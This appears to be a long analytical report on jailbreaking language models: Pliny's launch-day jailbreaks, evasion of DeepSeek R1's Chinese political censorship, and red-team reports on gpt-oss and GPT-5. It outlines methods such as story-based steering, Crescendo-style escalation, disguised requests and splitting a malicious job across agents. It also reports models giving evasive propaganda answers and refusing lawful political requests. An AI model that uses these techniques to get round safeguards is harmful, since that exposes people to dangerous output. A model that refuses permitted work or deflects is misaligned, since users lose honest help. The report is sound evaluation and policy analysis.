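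Pliny's own experience is also less discouraging for defenders than the slogan, since the models Pliny found hardest to jailbreak in 2024 included those with strict filters. This fits Pliny and John V's view that protection belongs in the software around a model, not in the model's training. They would rather fix a hole in that software that lets an AI agent leak someone's credit card number than teach the model to refuse more questions. A classifier that runs outside the model is arguably the kind of safeguard they favour, although Pliny counts classifiers among the things that hold models back.

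Pliny describes jailbreaking as a public service, and told VentureBeat that responsible red-teaming is the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them before they get out of hand. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers have never fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks. Publishing a jailbreak helps the developer protect people if patches work. Otherwise, it mostly helps whoever copies the prompt, and the case for publishing has to rest on freedom of information or on showing the public how weak the safeguards are.

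### Objections to the posts

The most common complaint about GODMODE GPT was that it revealed nothing new. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article wrote that the right search would turn up basically all of it, which was unsurprising for a model trained on the internet. BGR made the same point but added that a search would take longer. This argument about uplift seems right for car theft and swearing. For drug or weapon recipes, its strength depends on whether GPT-4o could also help when a step failed, which screenshots of a first answer don't show.

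Another objection is that the techniques are old. Pliny would hardly deny this, having entered Anthropic's challenge with templates described in the podcast transcript as "some old templates". When Anthropic researchers published work on jailbreaks that build up over several messages, John V complained that hackers had been doing this for a long time. If a year-old template works on a new model with a few changes, the post is poor evidence of the poster's ingenuity. But it is still rather good evidence about the model's hardening, and the developer's failure is greater because it had a year to prepare.

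Other people object to publishing jailbreaks. VentureBeat asked Pliny about those who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, especially after people used Microsoft's image generator to make deepfakes of Taylor Swift. Pliny answered that "offense is the best defense", and that it was unclear whether the user, the developer or the model is responsible for such an image.

This does not really answer the objection, which is about giving strangers a working method. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell the vendor first and allow some time for a fix. Posting a prompt within four hours of a launch leaves no time for that. Pliny accepts the principle of waiting in another case, having told Latent Space that Anthropic should publish its data but could do so after a delay. However, anyone who waits to post a jailbreak risks losing the chance to be first.

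The harm from publishing a jailbreak prompt without a delay depends on who copies it. A skilled attacker would have found another way in, but someone without the skill or patience might not have, and GODMODE GPT removed even the small effort of pasting in a prompt. BGR expressed concern about this group, remarking that not all hackers might be as well-intentioned as Pliny. However, publicity got OpenAI to act within hours, and the company might have taken longer to act on a private report.

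### Speed or severity

Suppose one person gets explicit lyrics out of a new model in three hours, and another takes three days to find a technique that reliably produces accurate advice on a dangerous experiment. The first will get the headline before the second has finished. The second will also have more trouble demonstrating the result, because everybody recognises a swear word or the name of a drug, but posting accurate advice would be dangerous and most readers could not tell it from a confidently stated error.

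The rewards of being first should favour fast, vivid jailbreaks over serious ones, and the three episodes of 2024 mostly fit. The examples from GPT-4o's launch day were lyrics and X-rays, and the example for GPT-4o mini was a poem. GODMODE GPT went further, but its best-known examples are topics that readers already associate with forbidden knowledge. None of the three episodes established that GPT-4o could help someone do harm in ways that a search engine could not.

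"Speed of exploration is the metric that matters to me", Pliny told Latent Space, as opposed to whether a particular lab can lock down a benchmark for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those weapons are among the harms for which developers build their strongest safeguards. A poster who considers them beside the point has little reason to test the safeguards thoroughly, so a launch-day post from such a person is weak evidence that those safeguards work or that they fail.

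However, the wish to be first next time can also encourage work on broad jailbreaks, which developers take more seriously. A technique that works on many requests produces more screenshots and is easier to adapt to the next model. Pliny specialises in universal jailbreaks, which Pliny calls "skeleton keys", and named one for Claude Opus as a favourite, partly because it was so universal and partly because the results were funny. A jailbreak that Pliny calls universal may not meet AISI's standard, though, since a prompt can elicit swearing and answers about drugs and car theft but still fail on every subject that a classifier covers.

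The more serious warning that Pliny and John V claim credit for was about misuse. While experimenting with a feature that let Claude operate a computer, Pliny noticed that one jailbroken model could split a malicious job into small pieces and hand them to other AI agents, none of which would see enough of the job to refuse it. Pliny compared this to building a pyramid where each worker makes one innocent-looking part of a secret chamber. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had misused its coding tool, Claude Code. Pliny says the attackers used exactly this method, and John V said Pliny had posted about it 11 months before the attack.

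The warning came from sustained use of a new feature. It is much harder to show in a screenshot than a drug recipe is. TIME's short entry on Pliny mentions the speed of the jailbreaks and the follower count, but not the warning.

Other rewards depend more on severity. For Anthropic's challenge, Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's safety research, wanted one jailbreak that worked on all eight levels. Pliny objected that the questions changed from level to level and that the attack took several messages, so it was unclear what "one jailbreak" meant. The podcast's host thought Anthropic had unfairly changed the requirements. But Leike was asking for a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic was offering to pay for severity. The offer led to a dispute about the rules and the data, and Pliny, the best-known jailbreaker in the world, did not take part. In 2026 Pliny withheld one technique from publication,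 which shows that being first with a complete public prompt is not all that matters, even to the person who has gained most from it.

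## DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and the evasion of Chinese political censorship

Pliny compares refusals to censorship, and some refusals are censorship. The best-known examples come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, and that many people outside China were encountering Chinese censorship for the first time. The app would not talk freely about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or the status of Taiwan, but users soon found ways to get the model to discuss them freely.

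### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the most relevant articles. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The think tank CEIAS reported that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

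The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) do not apply to services not offered to the public in mainland China, according to a translation by the law firm Sidley. Under these rules, at least, DeepSeek might therefore have been free to give foreigners an uncensored app.

The measures set no refusal rate. TC260-003, a technical document from early 2024, supplied the details, and SESEC, a European standards project in China, describes it as the benchmark for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard based on that document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks and calls for providers to test for them with large banks of questions. The minimum and maximum refusal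 rates in the last two rows below come from a summary of the standard by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions.

| What the standard expects | Figure |
|---|---|
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000 |
| Sampled model output free of those risks | At least 90% |
| Keywords for filtering | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 |
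| Refusals in a sample of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals in a sample of 300 questions it should not refuse | At most 5% |

The limit on wrongful refusals matters because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined every question about China would fail. A model could presumably pass by giving the official position, which is how R1 usually answered.

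The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a provider can't meet it by adding a strict filter to an unrestricted model. R1 came out before the standard took effect, but if the regulator already expected something similar, that would explain why DeepSeek built political censorship into the model as well as the app.

### Where the censorship sits

Chinese chatbots have much the same layers as the American systems described earlier, including penalties for users. The standard calls for providers to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal content.

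The app's filters were the most visible layer of censorship in January 2025. When DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen in Chinese and English, it began to answer, then stopped and replaced the text with a suggestion to change the subject. The model had evidently generated at least part of an answer before other software removed it.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, located these filters by reading the traffic between five Chinese chatbots and the user's browser. Three experts on Chinese information controls helped them choose 80 sensitive questions. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran the resulting 240 queries five times each between 9 and 16 March 2025. DeepSeek's service, running its V3 model with web search on, blocked 88 of the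 240 at least once. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14.

Some blocks came before the model had written anything. These were very consistent, and every query that triggered one contained a combination of keywords that also triggered it alone, so this filter probably uses a list of keywords. Other blocks came after a web search, when the list of results had already reached the user's computer. DeepSeek answered 88% of queries when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. The search may have brought in forbidden material, or the queries that prompted a search may have been more sensitive.

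Most of DeepSeek's blocks came while the answer was appearing on the screen. They were inconsistent because they depended on what the model wrote. The question "Who is the leader of China?" triggered the filter because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. The deleted answers were nearly as long as complete ones, so the user's computer had often received almost the whole text before it disappeared.

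It is less clear how the output filter identifies what to block. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes hundreds of questions to DeepSeek about labour rights and concludes that the system blocks certain meanings, whatever words express them. That would make it more like a classifier than a word list. But Ablove and colleagues used simple changes of wording to get past every input and output filter they encountered, and a good classifier of meaning should have been harder to evade this way.

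DeepSeek also applies a filter to its API, which programmers use to connect other software to its models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited R1 by sending 646 sensitive prompts in Chinese through the API, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

All of these filters run on the provider's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights or another company hosts the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) gives a clear example involving Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's service refused 20 questions about company reports, and a third-party host running the same model answered all 20. Eight of the questions concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. Six concerned Nintendo and had no political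 content.

A downloaded copy of R1 keeps any censorship that DeepSeek trained into the weights. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, cites an X user who ran DeepSeek locally and found that it still repeated propaganda. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) believe R1 was the first model to carry this kind of censorship into copies that people run privately. They report that R1 either refused outright or, far more often, skipped its reasoning and gave a stock patriotic reply. For instance, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it wrote that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

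### Getting R1 to talk

Ian Webster, who runs the AI-testing company Promptfoo, published *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* in January, within 11 days of R1's release. Users and testers got answers to censored questions by changing the country, presenting the question as history or fiction, or disguising the request. Webster wrote that R1 "can be trivially jailbroken" and guessed that DeepSeek had done the bare minimum to satisfy the authorities.

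That guess is consistent with how easy the censorship was to evade, but Webster had no inside knowledge of DeepSeek, and Promptfoo sells tools for finding such weaknesses. The post gives examples but no success rate.

In May 2025, Naseh and colleagues tried a single technique on a local copy of R1, using 10,030 prompts that it normally censored. Taiwan was among the most common subjects, and Tiananmen was the most common historical event. They got full answers to 97.86% of the prompts, which makes the technique a universal jailbreak for political questions. R1 refused the other 215, mostly after reasoning at length about the question. The technique bypassed only the model's own censorship, so someone using DeepSeek's app would still have had to get past the app's filters.

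### How much R1 censored

Promptfoo's estimate that R1 censored about 85% of its answers on sensitive topics spread widely because it was early and simple. Webster's team wrote some questions and used a model to generate more, for a total of 1,360, or about 20 per topic. They counted an answer as censored if R1 had skipped its reasoning.

Skipped reasoning is a convenient but imperfect sign of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined 300 responses from a smaller version of R1, half of them refusals, and found that only 60% of the responses with cut-off reasoning were refusals. Some of the rest may have been patriotic replies, which also count as censorship, so Promptfoo's 85% is not necessarily too high.

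The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Naseh and colleagues gave Promptfoo's 1,156 censored prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which also refused about 83% of them. Many asked for help with something harmful or illegal that happened to involve China. Only about 200 were censored by R1 but answered by the American model. However, the two models may have refused the other 950 or so for different reasons. For example, R1 responded to a request for help with illicit broadcasting in Taipei by insisting that Taiwan is part of China, an unusual response to a request to break broadcasting rules.

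Naseh and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of refusal. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept only the remaining questions that R1 censored. The resulting 10,030 prompts cannot be used to calculate R1's refusal rate, because the set includes only prompts that R1 censored.

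To measure how often R1 censored its answers, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on 86. The Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a catastrophic famine, had the lowest rate, at 67%. R1 was surprisingly more open about the famine than about present-day politics, possibly because DeepSeek cared most about the questions a regulator was likely to ask.

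Pan and Xu found a much lower refusal rate. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The other Chinese models ranged from 10% to 60%, and the American ones from 0% to 2.8%.

The gap between 36% and over 90% is probably due mainly to what each study counted. Pan and Xu counted short replies containing typical refusal phrases. Naseh and colleagues also counted patriotic non-answers, which made up 97.3% of the censored responses in their main set. Pan and Xu caught some of these non-answers with a separate measure of accuracy, which classed about 22% of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

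These studies don't prove that the law caused the refusals, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. Decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese training data, which could also explain them. But the difference between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which a general lack of ability or data would not explain. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also a version released before the measures took effect, which suggests that they mattered, though it is only one model.

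A comparison with V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, also suggests that DeepSeek added censorship while turning V3 into R1. V3 censored only 13% of the 10,030 prompts when Naseh and colleagues ran it on Microsoft's servers. Some drop was inevitable because they had selected the prompts based on R1's censorship, not V3's, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. DeepSeek seems to have tightened the censorship further in a May 2025 update. Wiggers (2025), in *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*, reported that the developer of SpeechMap, a site that compares how models treat contentious subjects, found the new version less likely to criticise the Chinese government.

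### Retraining instead of jailbreaking

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer political questions. Because the retraining changed the model's weights, users could get answers without a special prompt and more reliably than with a jailbreak.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and built a system to detect censorship in several languages. It used the system to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored replies, then trained R1 on factual answers to them. Perplexity said that finding good answers was one of the hardest parts, but did not disclose where it got them. According to Sherwood News, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, gave examples of questions the model would now answer, including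 who Xi Jinping is and how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges assessed whether it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised reply. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's page for the model on the hosting site Hugging Face, describes it as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that it performed about as well as the original on reasoning benchmarks.

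An independent test supports the claim about refusals. Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 prompts through R1 1776 and found no censored responses. They also compared its answers with those of the jailbroken original R1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the jailbroken R1 more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen.

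This result casts some doubt on Perplexity's claim of accuracy, although Naseh and colleagues had an interest in their method doing well, and AI judges make mistakes about obscure dissidents. The result also suggests that the original R1 had learned a good deal about these subjects but left it out of its answers.

R1's censorship mostly did not carry over to the six smaller models DeepSeek released, which were built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models and trained on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found that none of the six censored more than 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. They also found the censorship easy to restore. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more evasive on other political subjects too.

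### Newer models

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of recent models. It tested DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 on 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi helped plan a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

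This design rules out general caution about politics as the explanation for the Chinese models' refusals. American models showed the same tendency more weakly, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express a view. They even refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. In Chinese, they refused outright less often than in English, but 23% of their answers to political requests were deflections, compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only refusals would therefore understate how restricted the models are in Chinese.

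Liu and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, with up to 64 attempts per request. In preliminary results, it overcame 74.5% of the Chinese models' initial refusals in English. The search used a separate set of 144 requests about authoritarian politics, so the figure does not measure how easily the refusals about petitions could be overcome. Models that refused more often were no harder to jailbreak, so a high refusal rate is not good evidence of strong protection.

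Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, varied more by language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, found that the model matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported an earlier CAISI finding that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did. CAISI is not disinterested, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the spread of Chinese models as a possible risk to US national security, but its findings agree with those of the academic audits.

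Users might never notice the censorship in ordinary work. The financial study recorded only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, excluding 20 refusals from Moonshot's own service. Slanted answers may be more common than refusals, and they extend to topics outside Chinese domestic politics. The think tank CEPA cites a 2026 report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda.

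Researchers disagree about how hard it is to remove the slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a second model trained on its answers that acknowledged the evidence. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove official framing. Both may be right, because training on ordinary questions can remove a stock reply, while a slant absorbed from millions of documents is more diffuse.

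Waight and colleagues (2026) found that state-coordinated media in training data can affect models the Chinese state does not regulate. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that researchers found the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A jailbreak cannot remove this slant, because the models are not refusing to answer.

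### Is it the same act as defeating a weapons safeguard?

Evading R1's political censorship takes largely the same techniques as evading a model's safety refusals. Webster attacked R1's political refusals with general-purpose tools, including methods from Microsoft and Meta, that testers also use on refusals about weapons. R1 resisted neither kind of attack well, judging by a test in which the security company Cisco gave it harmful requests. Someone who, like Pliny, objects to any limit on what a model may tell its user can also see the two kinds of evasion as morally alike.

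Most people would distinguish jailbreaks that evade political censorship from those that evade safety rules by what the rule protects. A safeguard against biological weapons exists because the answer could help someone kill other people. Knowing what happened at Tiananmen doesn't help anyone do that. On this view, evading R1's censorship harms no one and may do some good, even if the prompt is similar to one that evades a safety rule.

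Naseh and colleagues draw a more mechanical distinction, calling a refusal "global censorship" when leading models share it and "local censorship" when it is peculiar to one model and reflects its developer's policies or politics. This works well for sorting prompts, but developers can agree on a bad rule. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes research in which major American models often refused to criticise Xi but readily criticised democratic leaders. If every model refused in this way, the refusal would count as global but would be no easier to defend. A refusal would also count as local if one developer blocked a newly discovered danger before the others did.

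The Chinese authorities treat their political restrictions as the same kind of rule as other safety restrictions. Article 1 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, says the measures are meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. The technical standard lists subversion and harm to the national image alongside terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The Chinese word in its title can mean either "safety" or "security".

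The best argument for this position is that words can cause violence without containing a recipe. Many democracies ban incitement, and a government might reasonably worry about a chatbot that helps to organise a riot. But this doesn't explain the models' behaviour well. The activities in Liu and colleagues' requests were all lawful and peaceful, yet the Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When asked only to classify such criticism, three of the four models correctly labelled it as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse too much because being penalised for allowing forbidden content would hurt them more than blocking harmless content does.

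The free-expression argument is that people have a right to learn about their government, criticise it and organise peacefully. Human Rights in China argues that DeepSeek promotes the party's narratives and suppresses dissenting ones, including for users abroad. Ablove and colleagues found much the same blocking when they checked the chatbots from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which supports the point about users abroad. Those users are not subject to Chinese law, and the measures do not appear to require censorship by a service offered only outside China.

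R1's censorship is also objectionable because it is hard to notice. A model that won't help with a weapon usually refuses openly, so the user knows that something is missing. R1 mostly gave a confident reply that someone unfamiliar with the subject could mistake for an answer. The Swedish agency warns that people in the European Union could receive Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model.

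A jailbreak published to get around political censorship may also get around safeguards against harm. A prompt that gets a model to discuss Tiananmen may, with a different question, get help with a weapon, and the person who posts it cannot control what others ask. This added little danger with R1, because its safeguards against harmful requests were already weak, but it would matter more for a dangerously capable model that was otherwise well protected. Retraining can be more selective, since a developer can train a model to answer questions about Taiwan while still refusing to help with weapons. Perplexity's published tests covered censorship and reasoning, but not whether R1 1776 still refused dangerous requests.

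## GPT-5 in August 2025 and the security companies' reports

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the announcement came at 10 am Pacific time. Pliny claimed to have jailbroken the models the same day.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing, as Perplexity had done with R1's political refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. It therefore had to plan for retraining, a more serious threat than a clever prompt.

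### What OpenAI tested on gpt-oss

OpenAI itself retrained gpt-oss-120b, first rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, then training it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* that the retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the company's "High" risk threshold in both fields. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the retrained model.

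OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, was one of the reviewers but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Pliny's jailbreak was evidence about how well the refusal training worked, but it can't have added much danger if OpenAI's test was sound. A prompt that gets past the refusals only gives access to what the model can already do, and OpenAI had measured that after removing the refusals and adding extra training.

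OpenAI had tested the refusal training too, using StrongReject, an academic benchmark that combines known jailbreaks with forbidden requests. Depending on the category, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in 97.9% to 99.3% of cases, about as often as OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. On a harder set of conversations modelled on real use, most of them with many messages, it avoided unsafe output in only 69.2% of cases involving non-violent wrongdoing and 81.7% of those involving violence. These lower scores suggest that the jailbreak test was rather easy.

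The gpt-oss models were also worse than o4-mini at obeying the system prompt when a user's message contradicted it. In one test, the system prompt told the model not to grant access unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to persuade it to grant access anyway. The larger gpt-oss model withheld access 78.0% of the time and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that developers might therefore be less able to use the system prompt to prevent jailbreaks of gpt-oss.

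On launch day OpenAI also announced a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Weedon (2025) noted in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the challenge asked for "novel" vulnerabilities. Launch-day posts, by contrast, can reuse old templates. The challenge drew over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research centre MCML.

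Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago attacked the smaller model and found "impressive robustness", along with exploitable weaknesses in how it reasons before answering. Their description is more useful than "jailbroken" because readers learn that the refusals usually held and where they failed.

### Three reports on GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, having trained it with a new method called "safe completions", which teaches a model to help as much as it safely can instead of simply refusing. In principle, this could make a model more vulnerable to gradual attacks, because it has to judge at each step how much detail is too much.

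An OpenAI spokesperson told SC Media that red-teaming had taken about 5,000 hours (*GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*). CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes a larger figure from the system card of more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts across all campaigns. The smaller figure probably covers only part of that work. The campaigns prioritized subjects such as violent attack planning, biological weapons and jailbreaks that work reliably.

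GPT-5 did about as well as o3 and GPT-4o on StrongReject, a jailbreak benchmark, according to SC Media. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 was safer than o3 when it received malicious prompts.

NeuralTrust, a company that sells protection for AI applications, published its report on 8 August, one day after the release. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes a manual test of gpt-5-chat, one version of the model. Jordà gradually steered the conversation through a story without openly asking for anything forbidden. After three messages, the model gave instructions for a Molotov cocktail, which the report redacts. Jordà tried one objective and recorded a "successful instance", but did not give a success rate or say how many attempts failed.

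Tenable (2025), a larger cybersecurity company, also got instructions for a Molotov cocktail. It needed four questions, using Crescendo, a published technique in which each question goes a little further than the last. Tenable says it did this within 24 hours of the release, although its post is dated 11 August. The post shows screenshots of one conversation and calls the model "ChatGPT-5", which suggests that Tenable used the consumer product, but it does not specify the setting or give a success rate.

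SPLX, which sells automated red-teaming, ran a much larger test. Its *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), published on 8 August, describes more than 1,000 attacks on GPT-5 in each of three settings: with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that SPLX's own product had hardened. SPLX scored the model from 0 to 100, where a higher score means it resisted more attacks, and compared it with GPT-4o.

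| Model and system prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-5, SPLX's own | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, SPLX's own | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

"Security" covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, while "safety" covers harmful content and potential misuse. SPLX also tested hallucination and trustworthiness, where GPT-5 scored 100 with either system prompt. The one attack SPLX describes in detail disguised the text of a forbidden request, and GPT-5 complied. SPLX had found similar weaknesses in Grok 4 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

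### "Nearly unusable for enterprise"

SPLX's best-known line is that GPT-5's "raw model is nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". The raw model is the one with no system prompt, which is roughly what a programmer gets by connecting to OpenAI's API without writing any instructions. It is a useful baseline because it shows how the model behaves without rules from its user, but a company would rarely offer customers a model in that state. A bank's chatbot, for example, has a system prompt that at least identifies it as the bank's assistant.

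SPLX's business alignment score measured whether the model refused tasks outside its domain and avoided promoting competitors. Without a system prompt, a model has no assigned domain or competitors, so it could hardly have scored well, and GPT-4o scored zero.

The missing system prompt is a weaker excuse for GPT-5's other low scores. A model should refuse to produce harmful content whether or not a developer has told it to, and GPT-5 scored only 13.57 on safety. GPT-4o scored 81.95 on security, which shows that a model can do well in that category without a system prompt.

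Some of the results are hard to interpret. GPT-4o's security score fell by almost 30 points when SPLX added a basic safety prompt, although such a prompt is meant to improve security. GPT-5's overall score fell from 57 to 55 when SPLX replaced the basic prompt with its own, even though the unweighted average of the four categories rose from about 61 to 69. GPT-5's overall scores would make sense if safety attacks made up roughly three-quarters of the test, but SPLX does not give the weights.

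It is also unclear what the basic prompt was, because SPLX calls it "minimal, generic" when explaining its method but elsewhere describes it as OpenAI's own. If it was generic, the test may be weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, since OpenAI supplies the system prompt there.

Press coverage blurred these distinctions. SecurityWeek's headline combined NeuralTrust's jailbreak with SPLX's verdict and left out the words "raw model". NeuralTrust had shown one success and SPLX had based its verdict on a different test, but a reader could easily conclude that researchers found GPT-5 unusable because they had jailbroken it. CyberScoop called the raw model the "default version" and wrote that GPT-5 "completely fails on core security and safety metrics".

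Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5* was clearer. It restated the overall scores as failure rates of 89% with no system prompt, 43% with the basic one and 45% with SPLX's. Those are poor results, but they are shares of attacks that SPLX chose, and an ordinary customer service chatbot also gets harmless requests.

The headline is therefore a fair warning against deploying GPT-5 without instructions, but it is misleading as a judgment of the model itself. GPT-4o scored only 29 without instructions, and companies had been building products on it for over a year.

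### One success, a rate and a test others can repeat

NeuralTrust and Tenable showed that GPT-5 could give the forbidden answer, but not how often it would. A screenshot of a rare success looks the same as one from a method that always works. The "three messages" and "four questions" in the reports are the lengths of the successful conversations, so we can't tell from them how many conversations the researchers had.

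Anyone comparing models needs to know how often a jailbreak succeeds, because a single success can't show that GPT-5 was weaker than GPT-4o or stronger than Grok 4. A low success rate may not matter much to a patient attacker, who can keep trying. NeuralTrust told SecurityWeek that it had jailbroken GPT-5 in "controlled trials", which sounds like a measurement, but it described the results as qualitative in its own report.

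SPLX did publish rates, but a rate depends on which attacks are used. GPT-5 had done fairly well against the known jailbreaks OpenAI chose, but it did terribly against the attacks SPLX chose. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had "probably" used very specific tests that were irrelevant to industry. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, had said that its own red team ranked GPT-5 among the safest models OpenAI had made. Without the prompts from both sides, an outsider can't tell which tests were closer to real use.

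None of the three reports can be properly replicated. Tenable's is the easiest to attempt because its screenshots show the conversation, but GPT-5's answers vary and Tenable noted that OpenAI was already making fixes. NeuralTrust withheld the important details, which was responsible but means readers have to take its word. SPLX published only one example from more than 1,000 attacks and did not publish its hardened prompt. Press reports also give slightly different scores from those now on SPLX's page, such as 2.4% instead of 2.26 for security.

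OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 are no easier to repeat. StrongReject is public, but in the gpt-oss tests OpenAI combined StrongReject's jailbreaks with its own requests and graded the answers with its own models. Results on gpt-oss are the easiest to check because anyone can keep an unchanged copy of the model.

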